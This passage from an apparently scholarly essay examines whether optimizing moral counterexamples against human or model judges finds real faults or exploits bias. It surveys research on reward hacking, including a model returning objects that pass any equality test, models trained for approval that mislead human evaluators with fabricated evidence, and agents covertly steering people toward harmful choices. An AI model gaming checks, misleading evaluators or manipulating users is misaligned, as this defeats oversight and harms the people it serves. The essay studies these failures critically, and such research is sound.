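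The calculation also implies that a rejection deserves more suspicion when it took many attempts to find. If philosophers have tested a principle for decades, its remaining counterexamples are probably rare, and a larger share of judges' rejections will be mistakes. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. A language model attempted problems until an automatic checker accepted an answer, and human experts then examined a sample of the accepted answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was 28% for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

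The model solves easy problems early, leaving later attempts for problems it rarely gets right, even though the checker doesn't get worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same thing in programming. When accepting faulty code was penalized, more attempts soon helped less and then did net harm.

### Several frames at once

A search program could use far more than the three frames considered earlier. If each of *k* independent frames has a 20% chance of turning a judge against the principle's answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is

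1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>

This is 67% with five frames and 89% with ten. Outside a laboratory, frames would often push in opposite directions, but a program would choose ones that all push towards rejection.

But independence is only an assumption, and Demaree-Cotton calls the question untested. The 20% average could mean that anyone's verdict has a 20% chance of depending on a given frame, or that a fifth of people are swayed by every frame and the rest by none. In the second case, ten frames would change no more verdicts than one. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between, because research outside ethics suggests that different people are open to different frames. Ten frames might therefore sway anywhere from 20% to 89% of judges. Even 20% could create a majority against the principle if 40% of judges already rejected its answer.

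Frames might also interfere with one another. A case that features a crying mother, uses the word "kill" and follows a disturbing example could make judges suspicious. A program could avoid that by trying one frame at a time and keeping whichever strengthens the rejection.

Suppose the program rewords each of the 10,000 cases up to ten times, stopping when a panel rejects the principle's answer. If each wording of a case that isn't a genuine counterexample has an independent 20% chance of being rejected, the panel will eventually reject 89% of those cases, along with practically all of the genuine ones. About 1.1% of the rejected cases will then be genuine, compared with 1% of the original 10,000, so a rejection is almost no evidence that a case is genuine.

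### What happened with reward models

Reward models let researchers study how a proxy fails when answers are optimized against it, because they can set up the experiment so that they know the right answer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels. Then they optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

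One way of optimizing was *best-of-n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the answering model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers from where they started using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

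KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

so going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 only raises it from about 6 to 10. With *d* as the square root of KL, the average gold score *R* followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α is roughly how much optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and beyond that point answers get worse as their proxy scores rise. Larger proxy models had a lower β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimization. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

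If independent, bell-shaped noise were the only problem, the gold score would always have risen with the proxy score, as fault does in the table above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length, even in answers that are far too long. Moral judges could make a similar error. In ordinary life, a scene that horrifies us usually contains something bad, but this may not hold when a program selects descriptions for how much they horrify people.

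In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found the same rise and fall in programming in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a model by rewarding it for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but on the complete set it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, because the model had learned tricks such as returning an object that compares as equal to any answer the test expects.

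The decline isn't inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the true score in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. So it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the true score.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the rise and fall occurs. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. With few candidates, the correct answers usually win because of their higher average. With many candidates, an incorrect answer usually wins because some of them score extremely high. If both sets of scores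 follow bell curves, incorrect answers catch up at around

*n*\* = exp( (μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²) )

candidates, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

We can apply the same formula to counterexamples, with genuine ones in place of correct answers and spurious ones in place of incorrect answers. Suppose genuine cases score 2 points higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If spurious cases have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at around 3,000 candidates; if it is 2, they do so at around 7. The formula is only a rough guide, and it ignores that spurious cases may be far more numerous, which would let them catch up sooner. But it shows that the top case can be spurious even when genuine cases score higher on average, and that a fairly small change in how much spurious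 cases vary can greatly change how much searching is safe.

How much searching pays off also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per question. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in line with

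√min(ln *C*, KL)

where *C* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Since KL is close to ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large, the number of candidates worth trying grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team that trained a model on a few hundred human verdicts couldn't make up for the shortage by generating 100,000 moral cases.

It is less clear how far this applies when people judge the cases. People seem harder to fool, at least in some ways. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to seek high scores from a leading reward model, and it found gibberish that scored better than sensible answers from GPT-5. Random gibberish scored badly, so the high scores came from the search and not just from the strangeness of the text. A human judge would have rejected all the gibberish. But Gao and colleagues note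 that their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. A moral search with human judges faces a similar gap, with no gold model for detecting when the true score starts to fall.

### Objections

A bigger search finds more genuine failures as well as more errors. In the 1% example, a program that generates 100,000 cases instead of 10,000 will produce 1,000 genuine counterexamples, and judges will reject the principle's answer in about 900 of them. Philosophers might never have thought of most of these. But judges will also reject its answer in 19,800 cases where it is right, and separating the two groups would take about 3,450 hours at ten minutes a case. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would help if bias follows a bell curve, but could make things worse if it has heavy tails.

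The mistakes may also multiply if the program learns from the cases it selects. *NOVA* (2026) analyses systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes an imperfect check. When the kept results shape later attempts, the system can repeat and reinforce its mistakes. In our example, 96% of the rejected cases are spurious, so a generator trained on them would mostly learn to write spurious cases.

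A more promising reply is to limit how the program can present cases. If every case had to follow the same plain template, var(*B*) would fall, and fault would make up a larger share of any high score. For example, if bias had three times the variance of fault and the template made the two variances equal, fault's share would double from a quarter to a half. This seems well worth doing, especially since rewording a case adds only bias.

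But a template can't remove bias that comes from the situation itself. If Unger is right that people react differently to moving a person into an object than to moving the object into the person, a program could exploit this even in plain prose. Limiting how many words the program may change wouldn't be enough either, because replacing "save" with "kill" changes only one word.

Limits can also exclude good cases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces the scores of unusual answers in best-of-n because reward models are less reliable about them. This largely prevented the rise and fall in quality, but the paper warns that too much caution can exclude better answers that are only slightly unusual. That is a particular problem for moral counterexamples, which tend to be unusual. For example, few people ever have to lie to a murderer who is looking for his victim. If a rule against strange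 cases cut the variance of fault and bias by the same proportion, fault's share of the score wouldn't change, but the program would find fewer serious faults.

Another option is to choose a candidate at random, with better odds for those that scored higher, instead of always taking the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. Random selection helped only modestly, and the best setting depended on the type of error.

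A single genuine counterexample refutes a universal principle, whatever the proportion of mistakes. So if even one of the 2,070 rejected cases is genuine, the save-the-most principle is false, despite the 1,980 mistakes. But we had already assumed that the principle was false when we supposed that 1% of the cases were genuine. In practice, we are trying to find out whether it is.

Suppose instead that we initially think the principle is equally likely to have no counterexamples or to have them in 1% of the generated cases. Judges will reject the principle's answer in 20% of cases if there are no counterexamples and in 20.7% if there are. A rejection in one randomly chosen case should therefore raise our confidence that the principle is false from 50% to only about 51%. Counting all the rejections would help only if we knew the rate of mistaken rejections almost exactly, since 10,000 cases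 would produce about 2,000 rejections if the principle were true and 2,070 if it were false.

So a critic of the principle would need a reason besides a case's score to think that the case is sound. Sometimes such a reason is easy to find. If a program tried 100,000 cases before it produced the one about lying to the murderer, that case would still refute "lying is always wrong", because we can see that saving the victim's life matters more than telling his pursuer the truth. How the program found the case matters much more when people feel strongly that the principle's answer is wrong but can't point to anything in the case that would make it wrong.

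## Experiments in which machines were optimized against human judgment

A person would not prefer gibberish to a sensible answer, so the failures of reward models don't prove that an optimizer could exploit people in the same way. To find out, researchers have to optimize something against human judgment and show the result to people, which they have done with arguments, computer programs, games and pictures. They usually optimized against a model of people's judgments, because training takes far more judgments than people can give, and then measured how much of the effect carried over to people.

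### Training models to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval on two tasks. The models had 7 billion parameters and were very weak by today's standards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

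The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. The task-specific reward came from a model that predicted people's judgments of such arguments, and the general reward came from a model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people checked code by writing a few simple tests.

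The results were then judged by 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten programmers. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because other people had already worked them out without a time limit.

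| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Errors by judges, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward, readers did worse than a coin toss.

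The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support wrong answers, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on tests they wrote themselves, which incorrect programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

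When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers, correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the approval rewards. That suggests the approval rewards caused most of the larger increase. A search for moral counterexamples can't use the same remedy, because nobody has the true answers to train on.

Later work casts doubt on how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The model being trained was given only a short opening, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When they reran this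 training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the whole story and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of the truth. When they kept the newer model but withheld part of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of the truth. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

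Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human oversight.

The criticism seems right about ordinary chatbot training, but a moral search is more like the flawed version of the experiment than the repaired one. Its score rewards rejection, and the loop doesn't contain the right answer, just as the reward model's input didn't contain the story. Real people accepted more wrong answers from a model trained with that reward model.

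The repaired version also gives some support to optimism about moral search. Once the model could get a higher reward by being right, it did so. If genuine counterexamples are easier to find than misleading descriptions, an automated search might mostly find genuine ones, even without labels identifying them.

The models in this experiment also had the advantage of being able to lie about the story. A generator of moral cases can't lie about an imaginary train, because whatever it writes about the train is true in the story. It would have to mislead judges by leaving things out, encouraging false assumptions, or drawing attention to the wrong facts.

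### Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) set out to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. They recorded people doing a task, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. They then tested the adversary on new volunteers.

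In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The predictive network chose the target square 76.4% of the time and 157 volunteers chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The adversary's advantage over chance was about three quarters as large with people as with the network.

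The adversary did this mainly by waiting until someone had settled on the target square, then assigning rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more prone to mistakes, and the average number of errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

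The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a volunteer could send money to the adversary, the amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust and then cut its repayments sharply. It earned significantly more than one that made repayments at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap.

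These results are good evidence that an optimizer can exploit people after training only on a model of them. The shapes task is the closest to a framing effect, because everyone saw the same number of each shape and only the order differed. The effect was small, but the adversary could change only the order and couldn't see how the person was responding.

The result with the squares is less like a framing effect, because volunteers who preferred the square that had paid them more often were responding sensibly to misleading evidence. A search program could mislead a judge in the same way by showing twenty cases in which saving the most people goes badly and none in which it goes well. The judge might then distrust the save-the-most principle despite judging every case correctly. A search that shows each judge only one case avoids this problem, because the judge has no earlier cases to generalize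 from.

An adversary's success also depends on how closely the model it trains against resembles people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a simple learning algorithm instead of human data. When they tried it on the network that imitated people, the network chose the target only 58.1% of the time. They also warn that a model of human choice may become unreliable in the unusual situations an adversary creates. To address this, they suggest testing the results on people, retraining the model on those people's choices, and repeating the process.

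In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since proposed a method for detecting whether a schedule of rewards is covertly steering people's behaviour. A search for moral counterexamples would need a different method, because a single written case has no reward schedule to inspect.

### Pictures that mislead people

Image classifiers are programs that label pictures, and tiny changes to the pixels can make them mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also mislead people. They added a filter to ten classifiers to imitate the blurring in human vision, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. They showed these pictures to 38 people, with each picture visible for about a fifteenth of a second.

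People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To test whether the changes just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added the same pattern of changes upside down. The flipped pattern was just as strong but caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither of the two permitted answers was correct, and the changes influenced which wrong answer people chose.

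Elsayed and colleagues counted an altered picture of a cat as still showing a cat because people who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. They point out that anyone trying to fool people with unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than people's own labels. Moral philosophers already have this problem when they use intuition to judge counterexamples.

Later work found a small effect even when people could look at the images for as long as they wanted. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly different versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In two of the experiments, neither version showed the animal or object in question. The changes shifted people's choices by 3 to 7 percentage points in the direction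 the classifiers predicted.

The researchers had deliberately asked a question that the main content of the picture couldn't settle. Moral dilemmas may be similar, since the obvious considerations support both sides and a small influence could change a person's judgment.

A better model can produce much larger effects. Robustified classifiers are trained to resist small changes to an image, which also seems to make them classify images more as people do. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used them to find changes that made about 90% of people's answers no longer match the original picture. Changes found with ordinary classifiers had little effect. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, though even 0.8 seconds is brief.

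With an effect that large, it isn't clear that people were wrong. If nine in ten no longer see a dog, the picture may no longer show one. The same doubt would arise if a program rewrote Push until 90% of judges changed their minds, so someone would have to check that the rewritten version was still the same case.

A paper by other researchers, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much less agreement between people and machines. The agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and pictures, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for which pictures they used and which answers they offered. Some of the apparent agreement came from people making educated guesses based on features such as colour.

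Classifiers made robust to adversarial attacks can still have weaknesses that people don't share. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four such classifiers on pictures designed to make each one disagree with another model. The classifiers predicted the choices of 60 people with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, which is about chance. People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority verdict of other participants predicted the same choices with 85% to 87% accuracy.

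A search for moral counterexamples that uses a model to predict people's verdicts might find wordings that change the model's verdict but not people's. Testing the selected cases on people would expose that failure. The search might also find wordings that change both, which such a test wouldn't expose.

### Steering people with advice and explanations

Words can carry claims, advice and arguments, so they may influence people in more ways than pixels can. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the image studies, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) named the targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest fears about AI. Recent experiments have measured some of the influence that text has on people, but none of them included a search for the most persuasive text.

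In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four ways of dealing with a financial or emotional problem, talk to an AI agent, and then rate the options again. The researchers considered one option good and three harmful. They instructed some agents to help and others to covertly push a harmful option.

In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% after talking to a helpful one. The difference was also large in the financial problems, though the paper's figures are inconsistent (62.3% against 35.8% in the abstract, 61.4% against 28.3% in the results section). Giving the agent a list of established psychological tactics didn't significantly increase the number of harmful choices.

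Unlike a written case, an agent can adapt to each person during a conversation. But the emotional problems are closer to ethics than a programming test is. The harmful options included self-blame and venting one's feelings, and calling those wrong takes some judgment about how people should live.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of explanations for wrong answers, and asked more than 200 people how much they trusted the answers. People trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most misleading explanations resembled those of experts, combining citations or statistics with a neutral tone.

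That matters for any plan to protect judges by making moral cases plain and unemotional. Suppose a new version of Push includes the dry statement that an ethics committee reviewed 212 similar incidents and criticized the bystander in 94% of them. The statement doesn't change how many people live, yet it might do more than a description of the heavy man's fear to persuade judges to reject pushing.

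*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) is the only one of these studies that measured moral verdicts on a standard philosophical case. Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged a version of Push. The advice came from ChatGPT, which had answered both ways when asked the same question in different words. Some participants saw its argument, while others saw only the recommendation. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the rest that it came from a moral advisor.

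| Stated source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

A chatbot's recommendation, given without a reason, made a difference of 54 percentage points, and adding an argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

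There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The researchers analysed only the 1,269 people who correctly remembered both the advice and its source, and people who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it. They also had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much each recommendation changed people's answers.

Someone who is unsure may reasonably defer to a person with better judgment. But the participants had little reason to think that ChatGPT's judgment was better than theirs, and its advice had been inconsistent.

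A generator could put advice inside a case, for example by adding a second bystander who shouts "Don't do it!" or a priest who says afterwards that pushing would have been a sin. Nobody seems to have tested whether a character's opinion sways judges as much as a chatbot's does. If it does, a search would probably find this technique early, because it takes only one sentence and fits almost any case.

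### An experiment that would fill the gap

No published study appears to have optimized a moral case against human verdicts. The optimization experiments mostly used tasks with a known answer or an obvious standard of success, and Krügel and colleagues didn't optimize the advice.

The missing experiment could start with plain versions of five cases, including Switch and Push. A language model would write 1,000 rewordings of each without changing the facts, and people would judge them all. Because the experiment wouldn't rely on a model of human judgment, any success would be against actual people.

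*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a method for making text as manipulative as possible while keeping its meaning close to the original. Adapted to moral cases, the program would choose the rewording *x′* of case *x* with the highest value of

*R*(*x′*) − λ*D*(*x*, *x′*) − γ*N*(*x′*)

where *R* is the share of judges who reject the principle's answer, *D* is how far the meaning has changed, and *N* is how unnatural the wording is. The constants λ and γ set the penalties for changing the meaning and for unnatural wording. A second run would replace *R* with 1 − *R*, to find the wording that makes judges most willing to accept the principle's answer.

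Automatic measures of meaning would miss some important changes. For example, deleting "not" can reverse a fact while leaving most of the text unchanged. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should therefore check the finalists against a list of facts. After giving a verdict, judges should also say how many people would die under each option and whether they believed the man would stop the train. Otherwise researchers might mistake a misunderstanding for a change of moral opinion.

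Luck would be a serious problem. With 20 judges per wording and about half of them rejecting the principle's answer, each measured share would typically be off by 11 percentage points. If the real effects of the wordings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 wordings would seem to raise rejection by about 40 points but really raise it by only about 7. The researchers would need to retest the top 20 wordings on a few hundred new judges each, then test the winner on another new group.

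The first round would require 20,000 people to each judge one wording of every case, for a total of 100,000 verdicts. Krügel and colleagues paid participants $1.25 for a five-minute study. At that rate, the round would cost about $25,000, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but little for an AI company.

The final test would compare the wording chosen to raise rejection, the one chosen to lower it, and a rewording picked at random. The random rewording is a control, like the upside-down pattern in the image experiment, and would show how much rewording alone changes verdicts. Some judges would have to answer quickly, while others would have unlimited time and could reconsider the next day. If the effect disappeared with more time, slower judging might be enough to prevent it.

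Suppose 75% of the new judges reject pushing under the first wording and 35% under the second. The facts are the same, so if there is a right answer, one of the two majorities is wrong. The researchers could also retest the best wording from random groups of 10 or 100 of the original 1,000, to see how quickly the effect grows as more wordings are searched. If even the best of 1,000 wordings hardly changed new judges' verdicts, wording would be a much smaller worry than the reward-model experiments suggest.

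A further round could reverse the restriction, with the program changing the facts of each case but always describing them in the same plain style. If rejection rose much more in that round, a search free to change both facts and style would probably change mainly the facts. Some of those changes might still be morally irrelevant.

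## Language models as stand-ins for human moral judges

A search through 100,000 cases would need two million human ratings, which would cost $500,000 at the rate of about 25 cents a verdict assumed for the experiment just described. Each new round would also have to wait for people to answer. A language model would be much faster. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that models can answer hundreds of questions quickly without getting tired. A large search would therefore probably use a *stand-in judge*, a language model that predicts or replaces human verdicts.

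### Two proxies in a row

When a language model stands in for human judges, the program measures the model's prediction of what people would say. That prediction is a proxy for people's actual judgments, which are themselves a proxy for whether the principle's answer is wrong. A case can therefore reach the top of the ranking because the model mispredicted people's judgments or because those judgments are mistaken.

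The earlier formula for a case's score needs one more term. If *S* is the score from the model, then

*S* = *M* + *B* + *E*

where *M* is moral fault, *B* is the bias in human verdicts, and *E* is the model's error in predicting those verdicts. If the three are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a high score that comes from moral fault is

*r*² · var(*M*) / (var(*M*) + var(*B*))

where *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and people's verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement in the pattern of scores, and 0 would be none).

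Suppose fault and bias vary equally, so that fault makes up half of a high score when people are the judges. If a language model replaces them and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.95 with theirs, fault still makes up 45% of the score. If the correlation is 0.5, fault makes up only 12.5%, and three quarters of the score is the model's own error. A stand-in could therefore work almost as well as people or be nearly useless, depending on how well it predicts their verdicts on the cases the search produces.

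### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers cautiously called this result "just one anecdote". They also noticed that the model diverged from people where intuitions compete. For example, it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Trolley cases involve a similar conflict between doing harm and protecting others.

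The scenarios also ranged from kind acts to serious wrongs, so a model can get a high correlation largely by telling the two apart. A search would compare cases that are much more alike, such as 1,000 versions of Push. If the model's errors stayed the same size but people's average ratings varied only a fifth as much as they did across the original scenarios, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.52.

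Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable. A common objection is that researchers would have to check a simulation against human data anyway, so they might as well use the human data. This is a good objection to replacing people in a psychology experiment, but it has less force against a search, which could use a model to screen 100,000 cases and people to judge the best 50, provided the screening works.

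Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether the agreement held after small changes to the text. They changed a few words in each of 30 original scenarios to alter its meaning. In one, a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

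Four models' moral judgments correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. One of the four, Centaur, did no better than the Meta Llama model it was based on, even though its developers had trained it on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) that some of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed about them more. Once the researchers accounted for both differences, the models were no longer significantly worse on the reworded scenarios. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, though, the analysis could easily have missed a real gap.

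Their stronger evidence comes from 72 new scenarios that also changed the meaning of old ones but made sense. They collected ratings from 727 Americans, and four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. GPT-3.5 was one of the four, so weak models can't be the only reason for the large drop that Schröder and colleagues found. Strange scenarios probably explain a good deal of it.

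But this defence depends on someone choosing sensible scenarios. A search program chooses its own, and the models made larger errors on scenarios that confused or divided people. Confusing cases may be fairly easy to remove, since GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. Removing cases that divide people would be a mistake, because that would exclude most serious dilemmas.

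GPT-5's ratings were also typically about a point away from people's averages on the nine-point scale, while random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average. An error of one point might be acceptable in an ordinary survey, but a search for counterexamples would pick out the cases where the error was largest and made the principle look wrong.

### Biases that depend on the model

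Some of these errors follow a pattern. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People often show *omission bias*, a preference for inaction over action, and the models showed it more strongly. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people did not have this tendency, and that both biases appeared across different models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma.

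Language models' tendency to answer "no" would make it easy to produce a false counterexample. A "no" to "Should the bystander push the man?" counts against the principle of saving the most people, but a "no" to "Should the bystander leave the man where he is?" counts in favour of it. Asking both questions and discarding contradictory answers would mostly solve this problem.

Omission bias is harder to remove. The save-the-most principle requires someone to act in both Switch and Push, so a judge with a strong preference for inaction will tend to reject its answer in both. When doing nothing saves the most lives, the judge will tend to agree with the principle. The search would therefore drift towards cases where the principle requires action, even if it was no more mistaken about them than about other cases.

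The choice of model can also decide whether a case counts as a counterexample at all. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports what happened when researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times for advice on each of the two trolley cases:

| Model | Case | Yes | No | No clear answer, or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Switch: pull the lever? | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | Push: push the man? | 0.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
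| o1-mini | Switch: pull the lever? | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | Push: push the man? | 40.1% | 19.4% | 40.5% |

Push would be an excellent counterexample to the save-the-most principle if GPT-4o were the judge, but with o1-mini, more answers would support the principle than oppose it. Both models are old, and newer ones won't necessarily judge more like people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that updating a model didn't always bring its judgments closer to human ones. So a team that had checked its stand-in against people would have to check it again after any update.

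GPT-4o's answers to Push also show why 1,000 answers from one model aren't like answers from 1,000 people. It never said yes, whereas 29% of the people who saw Push first in Wiegmann and Meyer's third experiment did. Dillion and colleagues (2026) found that asking a model the same question 500 times was one of the worst ways to estimate how people's answers varied. Asking the model directly for the spread of human answers, such as the share of people who would choose each rating, generally worked better, and a model standing in for human judges should probably be asked this way too.

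### Wording, pressure and motives

Models' verdicts also depend on how someone tells a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts and four others judge them. Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the researchers repeated the question. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%.

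Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, verdicts under different set-ups agreed only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

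A search can fix the instructions and labels in advance, or average over several versions of them. Point of view is harder to handle because it is part of the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared each model's judgments with its own, not with people's, so people might make some of the same flips.

Models also change their answers to match other people's opinions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. On moral questions, the models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers when the claim supported the right one, and changed 37.1% of their right answers when it supported the wrong one. On factual questions, they corrected more of their wrong answers (40.2%) and changed fewer of their right ones (31.8%).

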